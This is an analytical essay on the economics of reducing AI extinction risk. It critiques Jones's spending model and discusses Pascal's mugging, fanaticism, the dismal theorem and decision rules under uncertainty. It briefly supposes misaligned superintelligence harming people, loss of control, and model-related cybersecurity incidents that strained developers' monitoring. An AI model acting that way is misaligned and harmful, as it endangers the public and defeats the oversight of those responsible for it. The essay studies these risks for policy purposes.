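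### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result of 15.8% appears too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years removes only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of one year's GDP, but it costs 158%, roughly four times as much.

The formula seems to mix two units of time. Spending is a share of GDP over the whole ten-year period, but the value of life is a multiple of a single year's consumption. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth 12 decades of it. If the formula uses decades throughout, willingness to pay is 6% of a decade's GDP, the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 10 × 0.06 = 0.3, and optimal spending in the baseline case is zero. Optimal spending would be 15.8% again only if a life were valued at about $100 million.

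Jones avoids the problem in his introduction by taking the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk, which is a little over a year's GDP per person, and spreading it over the 10 to 20 years until the risk arrives. This gives 5–10% of income a year, without accounting for how much of the risk spending can remove. The model accounts for this and still produces a higher figure.

With consistent units and the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year if the whole risk falls within the decade. The simulations have the same unit mismatch, and correcting it would make the best amount zero in far more than a third of the runs.

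Jones's August slides also mention a smaller sum, $100 billion, which he called "straightforward" to justify. Spending that much every year for ten years would total $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American. At $10 million a life, this is worth paying if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by about 0.03 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points, so safety spending would need to be nearly three times as effective as he assumed to justify the cost.

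### How much risk the money would remove

Jones had no measurements to base that assumption on. In his October 2025 slides, *A.I. & Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called the simple value-of-life calculation "incomplete" because it leaves out how well mitigation works. The full model includes this as ξ, but ξ is still a guess, so he let it range from 0% to 99%.

It is also a guess about the extreme case of spending a whole year's GDP, which tells us very little about what the first billion dollars would achieve. The formula assumes that each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk. If the best projects get funding first, the average dollar in a small programme might do far more than the average dollar in a $31 trillion one. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 340,000. This is much easier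 to justify than spending 1% of GDP, although nobody has measured the effect of either amount.

A very large programme might run out of useful things to buy. At $1 million per researcher, $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 people, about 15 times as many as AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. Researchers need years of training, and the money has to take effect within a decade. If the budget grew faster than the supply of people, much of it would go on higher salaries for those who already work in the field. The programme could, however, spend a lot of the money on computing power, and automated researchers might do some of the work.

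Jones doesn't specify what the money should buy. He ends his August slides by asking which mitigation strategies are effective, and he offers two possibilities: slowing down while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. In *I think we will be ok*, a post about the conference where Jones presented the paper, Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable economically.

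If Gans is right, the cost of safety is mostly the benefits people give up by waiting, which won't appear in any safety budget. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made the related point that most of the mitigation measures in a well-known 2024 proposal would also affect how AI develops. Jones takes AI development as given and treats mitigation as a separate purchase, so his model doesn't include the cost of those effects.

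Some spending on mitigation wouldn't require a slowdown. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends public investment in cybersecurity, protection against biological threats, and technology for verifying how others are using AI. IFP prefers measures that cost little or have clear benefits even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely. Jones's model omits the other benefits of such measures, so it understates their value.

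*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection, criticising Jones and others for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without examining its incentives to harm or help them. The criticism matters, but it doesn't require a different model. Someone who thinks such a system might leave people alone can put a lower initial risk into Jones's formula, which will then give a lower budget.

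### A risk that arrives only once

In Jones's model, people who survive the decade never face the danger again. That makes the decade's spending look like a good investment, because people who spend once are safe from the danger for the rest of their lives if they survive. If AI developers keep building more powerful systems, the country may have to spend again in the next decade. Thorstad's point about continuing risk also applies, though less strongly, because Jones counts only the remaining lives of people alive today.

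In the model, a higher risk also leads people to spend more on reducing it. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Growiec and Prettner identified an opposing effect in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). People who think they may soon die become more impatient, so they invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including mitigation. In a post of the same name about their paper, Growiec and Prettner nevertheless concluded that a rational person would devote massive resources to reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

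A single decision also leaves no room for learning. Lashkari suggested a model in which society decides how far to adopt AI while it is still finding out how dangerous AI is. A government could start with a moderate programme and expand it if evidence of danger grew. That would be sensible only if warnings come early enough to act on, because waiting is dangerous if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that researchers build up over time, which gives a reason to start before the danger is greatest.

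Finally, Jones's method counts only deaths. Lashkari asked about AI catastrophes that people would survive, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of economic and political power. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price those harms, so the budget leaves them out.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones began his argument with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and he put the mortality risk at about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. He argued that if a country would give up that much to address a 0.3% risk, it might reasonably spend a similar amount on an AI risk that many experts consider at least as large.

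Jones acknowledged that the comparison has many limitations, that the pandemic was fairly short, and that there is "little sense" that 4% was the right amount to spend. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he had estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The 4% is therefore evidence that people will accept a large loss in an emergency, but not of how much they should accept.

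The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.3 million deaths occurred despite the response, so the risk Americans were responding to must have been greater than the share who died. The 4% of GDP was a loss caused by government rules and millions of people staying at home, not an amount anyone chose to spend on safety. Some of that loss would have happened without any policy.

Lashkari questioned the parallel with Covid-19 because the deaths were visible and the cost of the response was well defined. People could watch hospital admissions rise and fall, and governments could tighten or relax restrictions accordingly. An AI safety programme might spend 4% of GDP for ten years with no comparable sign that it was working.

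He also suggested comparing AI risk with climate change, whose trends are easier to predict. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on climate mitigation and prevention. By that standard, spending 1% on AI would be large but not unheard of, although climate spending goes to things the country knows how to build.

### Who would pay

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, argues that protection against extinction differs from protection against a pandemic because one country would pay for a benefit that goes to everybody. In a pandemic, a person who stays at home gets much of the benefit, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States paid for all the protection against extinction, about 96% of the lives saved would be elsewhere.

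Other countries would then be tempted to let the United States pay. Chevalier warned that if the United States restricted its own AI development, some countries might even take greater risks to gain the economic benefits, which would undo part of the reduction in risk. The typical person in Jones's model doesn't face this problem, because everyone else spends the same amount.

Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion and doesn't dispute his arithmetic. Her question is whether governments would ever spend so much, and she looked for an answer in what they spend on asteroids. An asteroid could also cause extinction, and no country can keep the benefits of deflecting one to itself. She estimated that American planetary defence had halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, this lowers each American's risk by about 1.2 in 100,000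 and saves roughly 4,000 expected lives:

$3 billion ÷ 4,000 = about $0.75 million per life

Jones used $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon, ten times as much. If he had used Chevalier's figure, his original formula would have given a best spending level of zero.

Spending on asteroid defence is low even though it is popular. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults thought it should be NASA's highest priority and 9% opposed it. She suggests that people may value avoiding extinction at less than the sum of individual lives, or may find low probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely given the poll. If it is correct, the asteroid figure reflects how governments respond to public pressure more than how much people value survival. Her estimate also rests on a guess that the programme halved the risk.

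AI developers face the same temptation as countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many harms from AI fall on people outside the company that developed it, so the company has less reason to pay to prevent them. Firms that spend heavily on safety may also fall behind competitors that don't. Jones told Gilson that this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A developer might reason that if it slows down, other developers will continue, and that it is probably safer than they are.

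Jones suggests taxing the graphics chips that developers use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax could discourage risky development as well. One country's tax would do little about developers in another, so he also points to the international agreements that control nuclear weapons.

### Current spending

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who analysed grant databases, estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. This is the best available estimate, but it covers only part of the field. It is cited in a 2025 New York Times column, reprinted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, and equals about 0.03% of the $300 billion that the column gives as 1% of American GDP. According to Chevalier, the United States alone spent about three times McAleese's figure on planetary defence in 2025.

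Grant databases mainly record grants from foundations and public funders. They usually leave out what AI developers pay their own safety staff and the computing power those staff use, so the true total could be much higher. But even if McAleese's method missed nine-tenths of the spending, the total would be about $1 billion, only 0.3% of Jones's minimum.

Government institutes are also small by this standard. IFP recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's institute for testing advanced AI, at least $84 million a year. This is a recommendation, not the institute's actual budget. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the President and Congress were reducing spending on AI risk while maintaining the budget for asteroids. Developers pay most of the cost of acting on a testing institute's results, so the institute's budget leaves out that spending.

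Counting developers' safety staff is harder because the total depends on which jobs are included. An engineer who stops a model from inventing facts improves both safety and the product. A security engineer may protect customers' data one month and work to prevent the theft of a dangerous model the next. A narrow count would include only people who study catastrophic risks, while a broad one could include much of a company's technical staff.

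Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work shows the difficulty. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, the move was worth $75 million a year, not far below McAleese's figure for the whole world in 2024. But few people would count all of that as spending on existential risk, because reliability work may mean preventing outages, and privacy work protects users from serious but not catastrophic harms.

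The move came after OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cybersecurity incidents involving their models. IFP takes those incidents as evidence that developers already have trouble monitoring and controlling new systems. Responding to them is consistent with matching effort to expected impact, because an incident gives developers reason to raise their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Developers also learn what to fix, so the next dollar spent on mitigation probably achieves more than it would have before.

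A developer that moves staff only after incidents will still neglect dangers that give no small-scale warning. But unlike Jones's programme, moving existing engineers doesn't require the company to find and train new people, so developers could expand safety work quickly, though work on their products would slow.

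## Very small probabilities and very large losses

Patrick Lin warned that enormous losses would break the expected-loss formula. In his example, quoted by Conn, a danger to everyone in the world has a probability of 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million. The formula still works well here if we count only people alive today. The expected loss is 80 deaths (8 billion ÷ 100 million), fewer than road crashes cause worldwide in an hour.

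The trouble starts when the possible loss is much larger than the present population:

| Lives lost | Expected loss at 1 in 100 million | Expected loss at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 80 | 0.008 |
| 100 trillion (a million more years of humanity) | 1 million | 100 |
| 10²¹ (an invented figure for a civilisation on many planets) | 10 trillion | 1 billion |

About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the bottom-right figure is larger than the total number of deaths worldwide over 16 years. A planner who followed the formula would take money from hospitals and flood defences to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen. However small the probability, some loss is large enough to have this effect. People also know least about the largest losses, so the budget ends up depending on the least reliable estimate in the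 calculation.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents. Pascal thinks the chance of this is perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead, Pascal replies that he is much less likely to receive so large a sum. His reply is a good one whenever the probability falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

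The mugger then claims to have magical powers and says he can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is:

(10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands the mugger his wallet. If he made a mistake, it was assigning the same probability to every promise, which meant he could no longer use his earlier answer.

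Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007. In his version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. This version is closer to a warning about AI, because the victim pays to prevent a loss.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view behind Pascal's decision. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introduction to the subject, compares a charity that certainly saves one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, and many donors could accept choosing it. Fanaticism requires them to keep choosing the gamble as the chance shrinks towards zero,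 provided the number of people it could save grows fast enough.

Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who could buy bednets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. This research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, so it has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

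### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism has its own problems. In its story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years and only 0.1% less likely to work, and he keeps repeating the offer.

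| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good on its own, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, the devil can start from any sure gain and offer a series of tickets, each better than the one before, until the probability of winning is as close to zero as he likes. If "better than" is also transitive (when C is better than B and B is better than A, C is better than A), the last ticket must be better than the sure gain.

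A theory that accepts this conclusion is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. A theory that rejects one of the trades is timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize can compensate for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to give up transitivity, by accepting every trade as an improvement but denying that the last ticket is better than the first. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each of the 50,000 trades and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

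The same argument applies to losses. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer period of it. A timid person would sometimes refuse a deal that greatly reduces the suffering but makes it slightly more likely.

Recklessness also has trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every actual prize is finite. Suppose someone holds one ticket for this gamble and can swap it for a second, independent one. Whatever prize the first ticket pays, they would rather have the second ticket, even though the two tickets are equally good before the draw. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory either has a problem of this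 kind or breaks an even more basic rule, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. A reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, and his main arguments don't assume that people should maximise expected value. He begins by questioning the intuition against fanaticism. In one study, jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson argues that if people treat 1% as zero, their reactions to much smaller probabilities deserve little weight.

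He then asks what someone who rejects fanaticism must say about choices of different sizes. Suppose they think saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one in a trillion chance of saving any number. If they would still take the gamble when the certain option saves only one person, then multiplying every outcome by 1,000 changes their ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If they would instead refuse the gamble however small the certain benefit, there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that saving any number of lives at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

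Wilkinson's last argument is about events that nobody can change. He assumes that the value of an outcome counts everything good or bad that has ever happened, including life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. With enough uncertainty about that past, the gamble is at least as likely as the certain option to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. Even an opponent of fanaticism should then prefer the gamble. But they know that if they spent years studying the Indus Valley and settled the facts, they would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

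This works only if the uncertainty is enormous. In the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses, the spread must be at least v ÷ ε, so if the certain option saves one life and the gamble has a one in a trillion chance of succeeding, the spread must be at least a trillion lives. He concedes that people may know enough about ancient history to rule out a spread that large. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that uncertainty about life on other planets is large enough in many cases, at least for probabilities down to one in a billion.

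Fanatics can be accused of a similar inconsistency. In the St Petersburg case, they know they will want to swap the first ticket whatever it pays, but they can't say in advance that the second is better. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, concludes from paradoxes like these that we must give up some intuitively compelling principles of rationality. So although Wilkinson's arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, accepting it does too.

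### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An old way to resist the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the St Petersburg problem, suggested this in a letter in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should do this whatever the stakes. Pascal could then refuse the mugger without estimating the value of the thousand quadrillion happy days he is offered.

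A rule that ignores very small probabilities gives different results depending on how finely someone describes an outcome. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 1/2 chance of ten happy years, which can also be described as a huge number of slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability. Under the second description, the rule ignores the whole offer. The same can happen with an AI catastrophe. Suppose an analyst puts its probability at 1% and ignores anything below 1 in 10,000. If the analyst divides the catastrophe into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The analyst then ignores all of them and counts the total risk as zero, so describing the danger in more detail has made the technology appear safer.

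*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes other problems with using a cut-off. A planner no longer cares how bad a possibility below the cut-off would be, or whether its probability rises or falls, as long as it stays below the cut-off. If the cut-off were 1 in 10,000, a laboratory with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a pandemic would have no reason to reduce that chance to 1 in 2 million.

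Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that doesn't depend on how the outcomes are divided up. A planner ranks outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a fixed slice of probability at each end, using those extremes only to break ties. Splitting the AI catastrophe into 1,000 scenarios then makes no difference, because together they still occupy the worst 1% of the ranking. But the edge of the slice matters far too much. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly larger chance of creating a single good life. Kosonen adds that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of trades that guarantee them a loss.

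### Limiting the value at stake

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, or on the utility people assign to it. If each additional happy year adds less value than the last and the total can never exceed the limit, the mugger eventually has almost nothing more to offer. Economists often assume a bounded utility function for this reason.

Bounded utility has odd results near the limit. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ extra happy years bring utility very close to the limit, and consider a coin toss that gives either those years or one hour of misery. Raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years barely improves the gamble, so a person with bounded utility would turn down the change if it added one second to the hour of misery.

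The bound can also make choices depend on unrelated facts. If enough good has already happened in distant galaxies, total value is close to the bound, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost nothing. Kosonen shows that bounded theories can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some when they are combined with the view that the value of lives adds up.

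For catastrophes, the relevant bound is on how bad things can get, and Beckstead and Thomas find that even harder to accept. They see no reason why each additional life of suffering should matter less than the last. If a billion deaths were almost as bad as anything could be, a government might refuse to cut the toll of a possible catastrophe from 8 billion to 1 billion if doing so raised its probability from 10% to 10.1%.

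The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would rather set formal decision theory aside when it gives results like these. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can sometimes do so without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This advice is reasonable for someone facing a mugger but less useful to a finance ministry, which needs to know in advance where the theory stops working and what to use instead.

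### The dismal theorem

Economists have a version of this problem. In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. The theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, there is no finite limit to what society should give up today to secure a little more consumption in a possibly catastrophic future.

The theorem requires utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does in the formula −1/C that Martin and Pindyck used. It also requires a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails come from ignorance. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from a limited record. Once they allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks, they have to assign a good deal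 more probability to extreme outcomes.

A simple example shows how the total escapes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that future consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.2% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.04% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each step is five times less likely than the one before but about ten times worse, so it adds about twice as much to the expected loss:

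0.09 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.80 + …

The sum does not converge, although the chance of any fall is only 1.25%. If each step were 100 times less likely than the one before, the sum would converge to about 0.1, and society should pay about 9% of today's consumption to remove the risk. The theorem therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall relative to how fast the harm grows.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls steeply and without limit as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. He thought the second condition led to absurd choices. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, then, as in Pascal's mugging, society should spend trillions of dollars to deflect a killer asteroid no matter how unlikely it is to hit.

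Putting a floor under consumption caps the loss and gives a finite answer. This table uses the fat-tailed example and assumes that anything worse than the floor stops there:

| Lowest possible consumption, relative to today | Share of today's consumption worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 10% |
| A hundredth | 25% |
| A thousandth | 44% |
| A millionth | 88% |
| No floor | Any share short of everything |

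Lowering the consumption floor from a thousandth to a millionth of today's level doubles the budget, yet nobody has evidence about the difference between living at those two levels, since people would starve long before reaching either. Weitzman also used a floor, and tied it to the value that society places on the survival of civilisation. Capping the loss in this way makes the expected loss finite, but the budget still depends on an ethical judgement about how bad the worst outcome is. Jones's model of AI spending also caps the loss, because it gives the rest of a person's life a finite value.

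### Whether AI risk is such a case

Most published estimates of the total risk from AI are far too high for that risk to count as a Pascal's mugging. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is about 12 trillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. Anyone who wants to dismiss AI risk has to argue that the estimates are wrong, because a 0.12% risk would be too large to ignore.

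The effect of one person's action is much smaller. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a donor contributes $1,000. If every dollar is equally effective, the donation lowers the chance by 1 in 10 billion:

0.001 × ($1,000 ÷ $10 billion) = 1 in 10 billion

With 8 billion people alive, that is 0.8 lives saved in expectation. This would compare well with bednets, for which Wilkinson cites an estimate of $3,710 per child's life saved. The donor doesn't need to count any future people, let alone 10²¹ of them. However, the 0.1 points are an assumption, and if the programme were a hundred times less effective, the donation would save fewer expected lives per dollar than bednets.

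Someone who ignores all probabilities below 1 in 100,000 would still tell this donor not to give. They would say the same to each of the 10 million people whose $1,000 donations could fund the whole programme. If all of them followed this advice, they would together forgo a 1 in 1,000 reduction in risk, which is a hundred times the threshold and so worth having under the same rule. Kosonen discusses such conflicts as "each-we dilemmas". In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she argues more generally that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism.

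The natural response is to judge the contributions together, as a policy. People think this way about elections, where a single vote hardly ever decides the result. The EA Forum article uses voting to defend work on existential risk against the charge of Pascal's mugging. Monton argues that individuals don't live long enough for gambles with a very small chance of success to succeed. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that such gambles can succeed across all of them. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want a long series of choices to maximise expected value, and that this should guide each choice in the series.

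These arguments rely partly on averaging, which works when there are many separate gambles. A thousand unrelated medical research projects, each with a 1% chance of success, will probably produce about ten successes. Extinction can happen only once, so its risk can't be averaged in this way. Treating the donations in the example as a single policy doesn't make the outcome more certain, because there is still a 99.9% chance that all 10 million donors together make no difference to whether humanity survives. The policy is worth funding if a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone is worth $10 billion.

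Kosonen shows how badly a policy of accepting long odds can turn out. In her story, Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer for fifty years, and then he will repeat the offer. The chance of heads ever coming up is extremely small, but the prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected value every time. Humanity accepts about 20 million times and almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

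Pooling contributions also helps only if it raises the probability of a good outcome. Ten million donors can fund research that one donor can't. But if 10 million people each gave a wallet to Pascal's mugger, the chance that he has magical powers and will keep his promises would still be 1 in 10 quadrillion. The positronium research is partly like the mugging, since no amount of money would make it work in a universe with the wrong physical structure. Safety research is more like the first example as long as further work makes success more likely. If the funded methods can't work on very capable systems, more donations to them won't help.

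A donor also can't choose for everyone else. If the other 9,999,999 people don't give, the $1,000 may buy nothing, and if they have already paid for the best projects, it may buy less than the average dollar did. Governments are better placed because they can fund a whole programme or bind a whole industry with one decision. Shulman and Thornley assume their package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, which is small but not minute. A minor reporting rule might lower it by only 1 in a million, but with 8 billion people at risk, that would still save 8,000 lives in expectation.

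When an effect is as small as a single donation's, even its direction is uncertain. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Buying the pint could just as easily make that future worse. A donation to safety research is more clearly connected to the risk, but it could still backfire, for example by making developers overconfident. If it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10 billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only a fifth of that amount, and the expected number of lives saved falls from 0.8 to 0.16.

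## Choosing when probabilities are not known

A government that shares Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of AI risk estimates can't use the expected-loss formula, but it still has to decide how much to do.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but have no probabilities they can trust. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is unknown in much the same way, and he doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing 10% over 60%.

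Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and people's choices do seem to imply such probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Those probabilities would describe the dogs' behavior without measuring how dangerous the road is.

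Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, although new technologies may be an exception. He uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where officials know that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5%, but not where in that range.

American regulators have no agreed method for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rule-making since 1981, but its techniques require analysts to quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. Decision scientists haven't agreed on what to do when analysts can't do this.

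### Four rules on one table of costs

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a government can do nothing about AI risk, make a moderate effort or make a strong effort. Unchecked AI would do 100 units of damage if it turned out to be dangerous. Moderate effort costs 4 units and prevents half the damage, while strong effort costs 10 and prevents all of it.

| Choice | Cost if AI is dangerous | Cost if AI is safe | Worst case | Greatest regret | Average at equal odds |
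|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Moderate effort | 54 | 4 | 54 | 44 | 29 |
| Strong effort | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The worst-case rule, which philosophers call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is strong effort, because its loss is never more than 10.

Minimax regret measures how much worse each choice turns out than the best one the government could have made had it known the truth. If AI is dangerous, the best choice is strong effort, with a loss of 10, and doing nothing has a regret of 90. If AI is safe, the best choice is to do nothing, and strong effort has a regret of 10. The government then chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again strong effort.

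A government could also treat the two possibilities as equally likely and choose the option with the lowest average cost. This is the principle of insufficient reason, and it also leads to strong effort. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary, because having no evidence about the odds is not a reason to think they are equal. The answer also depends on how the government divides the possibilities. Splitting "dangerous" into misuse and loss of control raises the assigned chance of danger from a half to two-thirds, without any new evidence about AI.

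The fourth rule is to minimise expected cost, which requires a probability, p, that AI is dangerous:

nothing = 100p

moderate effort = 54p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 50p

strong effort = 10

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 8%, moderate effort when p is between 8% and 12%, and strong effort when p is above 12%. A government that used any of the other three rules would therefore act as if the danger were at least 12% likely, so leaving out the probability doesn't make the decision neutral between optimists and pessimists.

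The choice changes if strong effort costs 60 whether AI is dangerous or safe:

| Choice | Cost if AI is dangerous | Cost if AI is safe | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 46 |
| Moderate effort | 54 | 4 | 54 | 4 |
| Strong effort | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The worst-case and regret rules now both lead to moderate effort. This case is easy because strong effort is worse than moderate effort whether or not AI is dangerous, so no sensible rule would lead to strong effort.

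Under minimax regret, the government should give up strong effort once it costs more than 27, but under the worst-case rule it should continue until the cost passes 54. At a cost of 50, a government following the worst-case rule would pay 46 more than it needed to if AI were safe, in order to save 4 if AI were dangerous. The rule has this serious defect because it ignores everything except the worst outcome.

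A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose an option. If experts agreed that p was between 15% and 40%, strong effort at a cost of 10 would have the lowest expected cost throughout the range. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. But breakeven analysis doesn't help when each option is best somewhere in the range, as is the case here with the forecasters' range of 0.12% to 20%.

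All four rules also assume that the table includes every important possibility. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI presents a harder problem than Knight's, because nobody can list all the harmful events, let alone give them probabilities. A government that chose strong effort because its worst case was only 10 could still suffer a disaster that the table did not include.

### When to plan for the worst

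The philosopher John Rawls used the worst-case rule in his theory of justice. But he thought it suited only unusual situations where the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

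Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein points out that this condition requires a rough judgment of probability, because calling an outcome unrealistic means judging it very unlikely. Without the condition, though, the government would have to plan for every disaster that anyone could imagine, including those threatened by Pascal's mugger.

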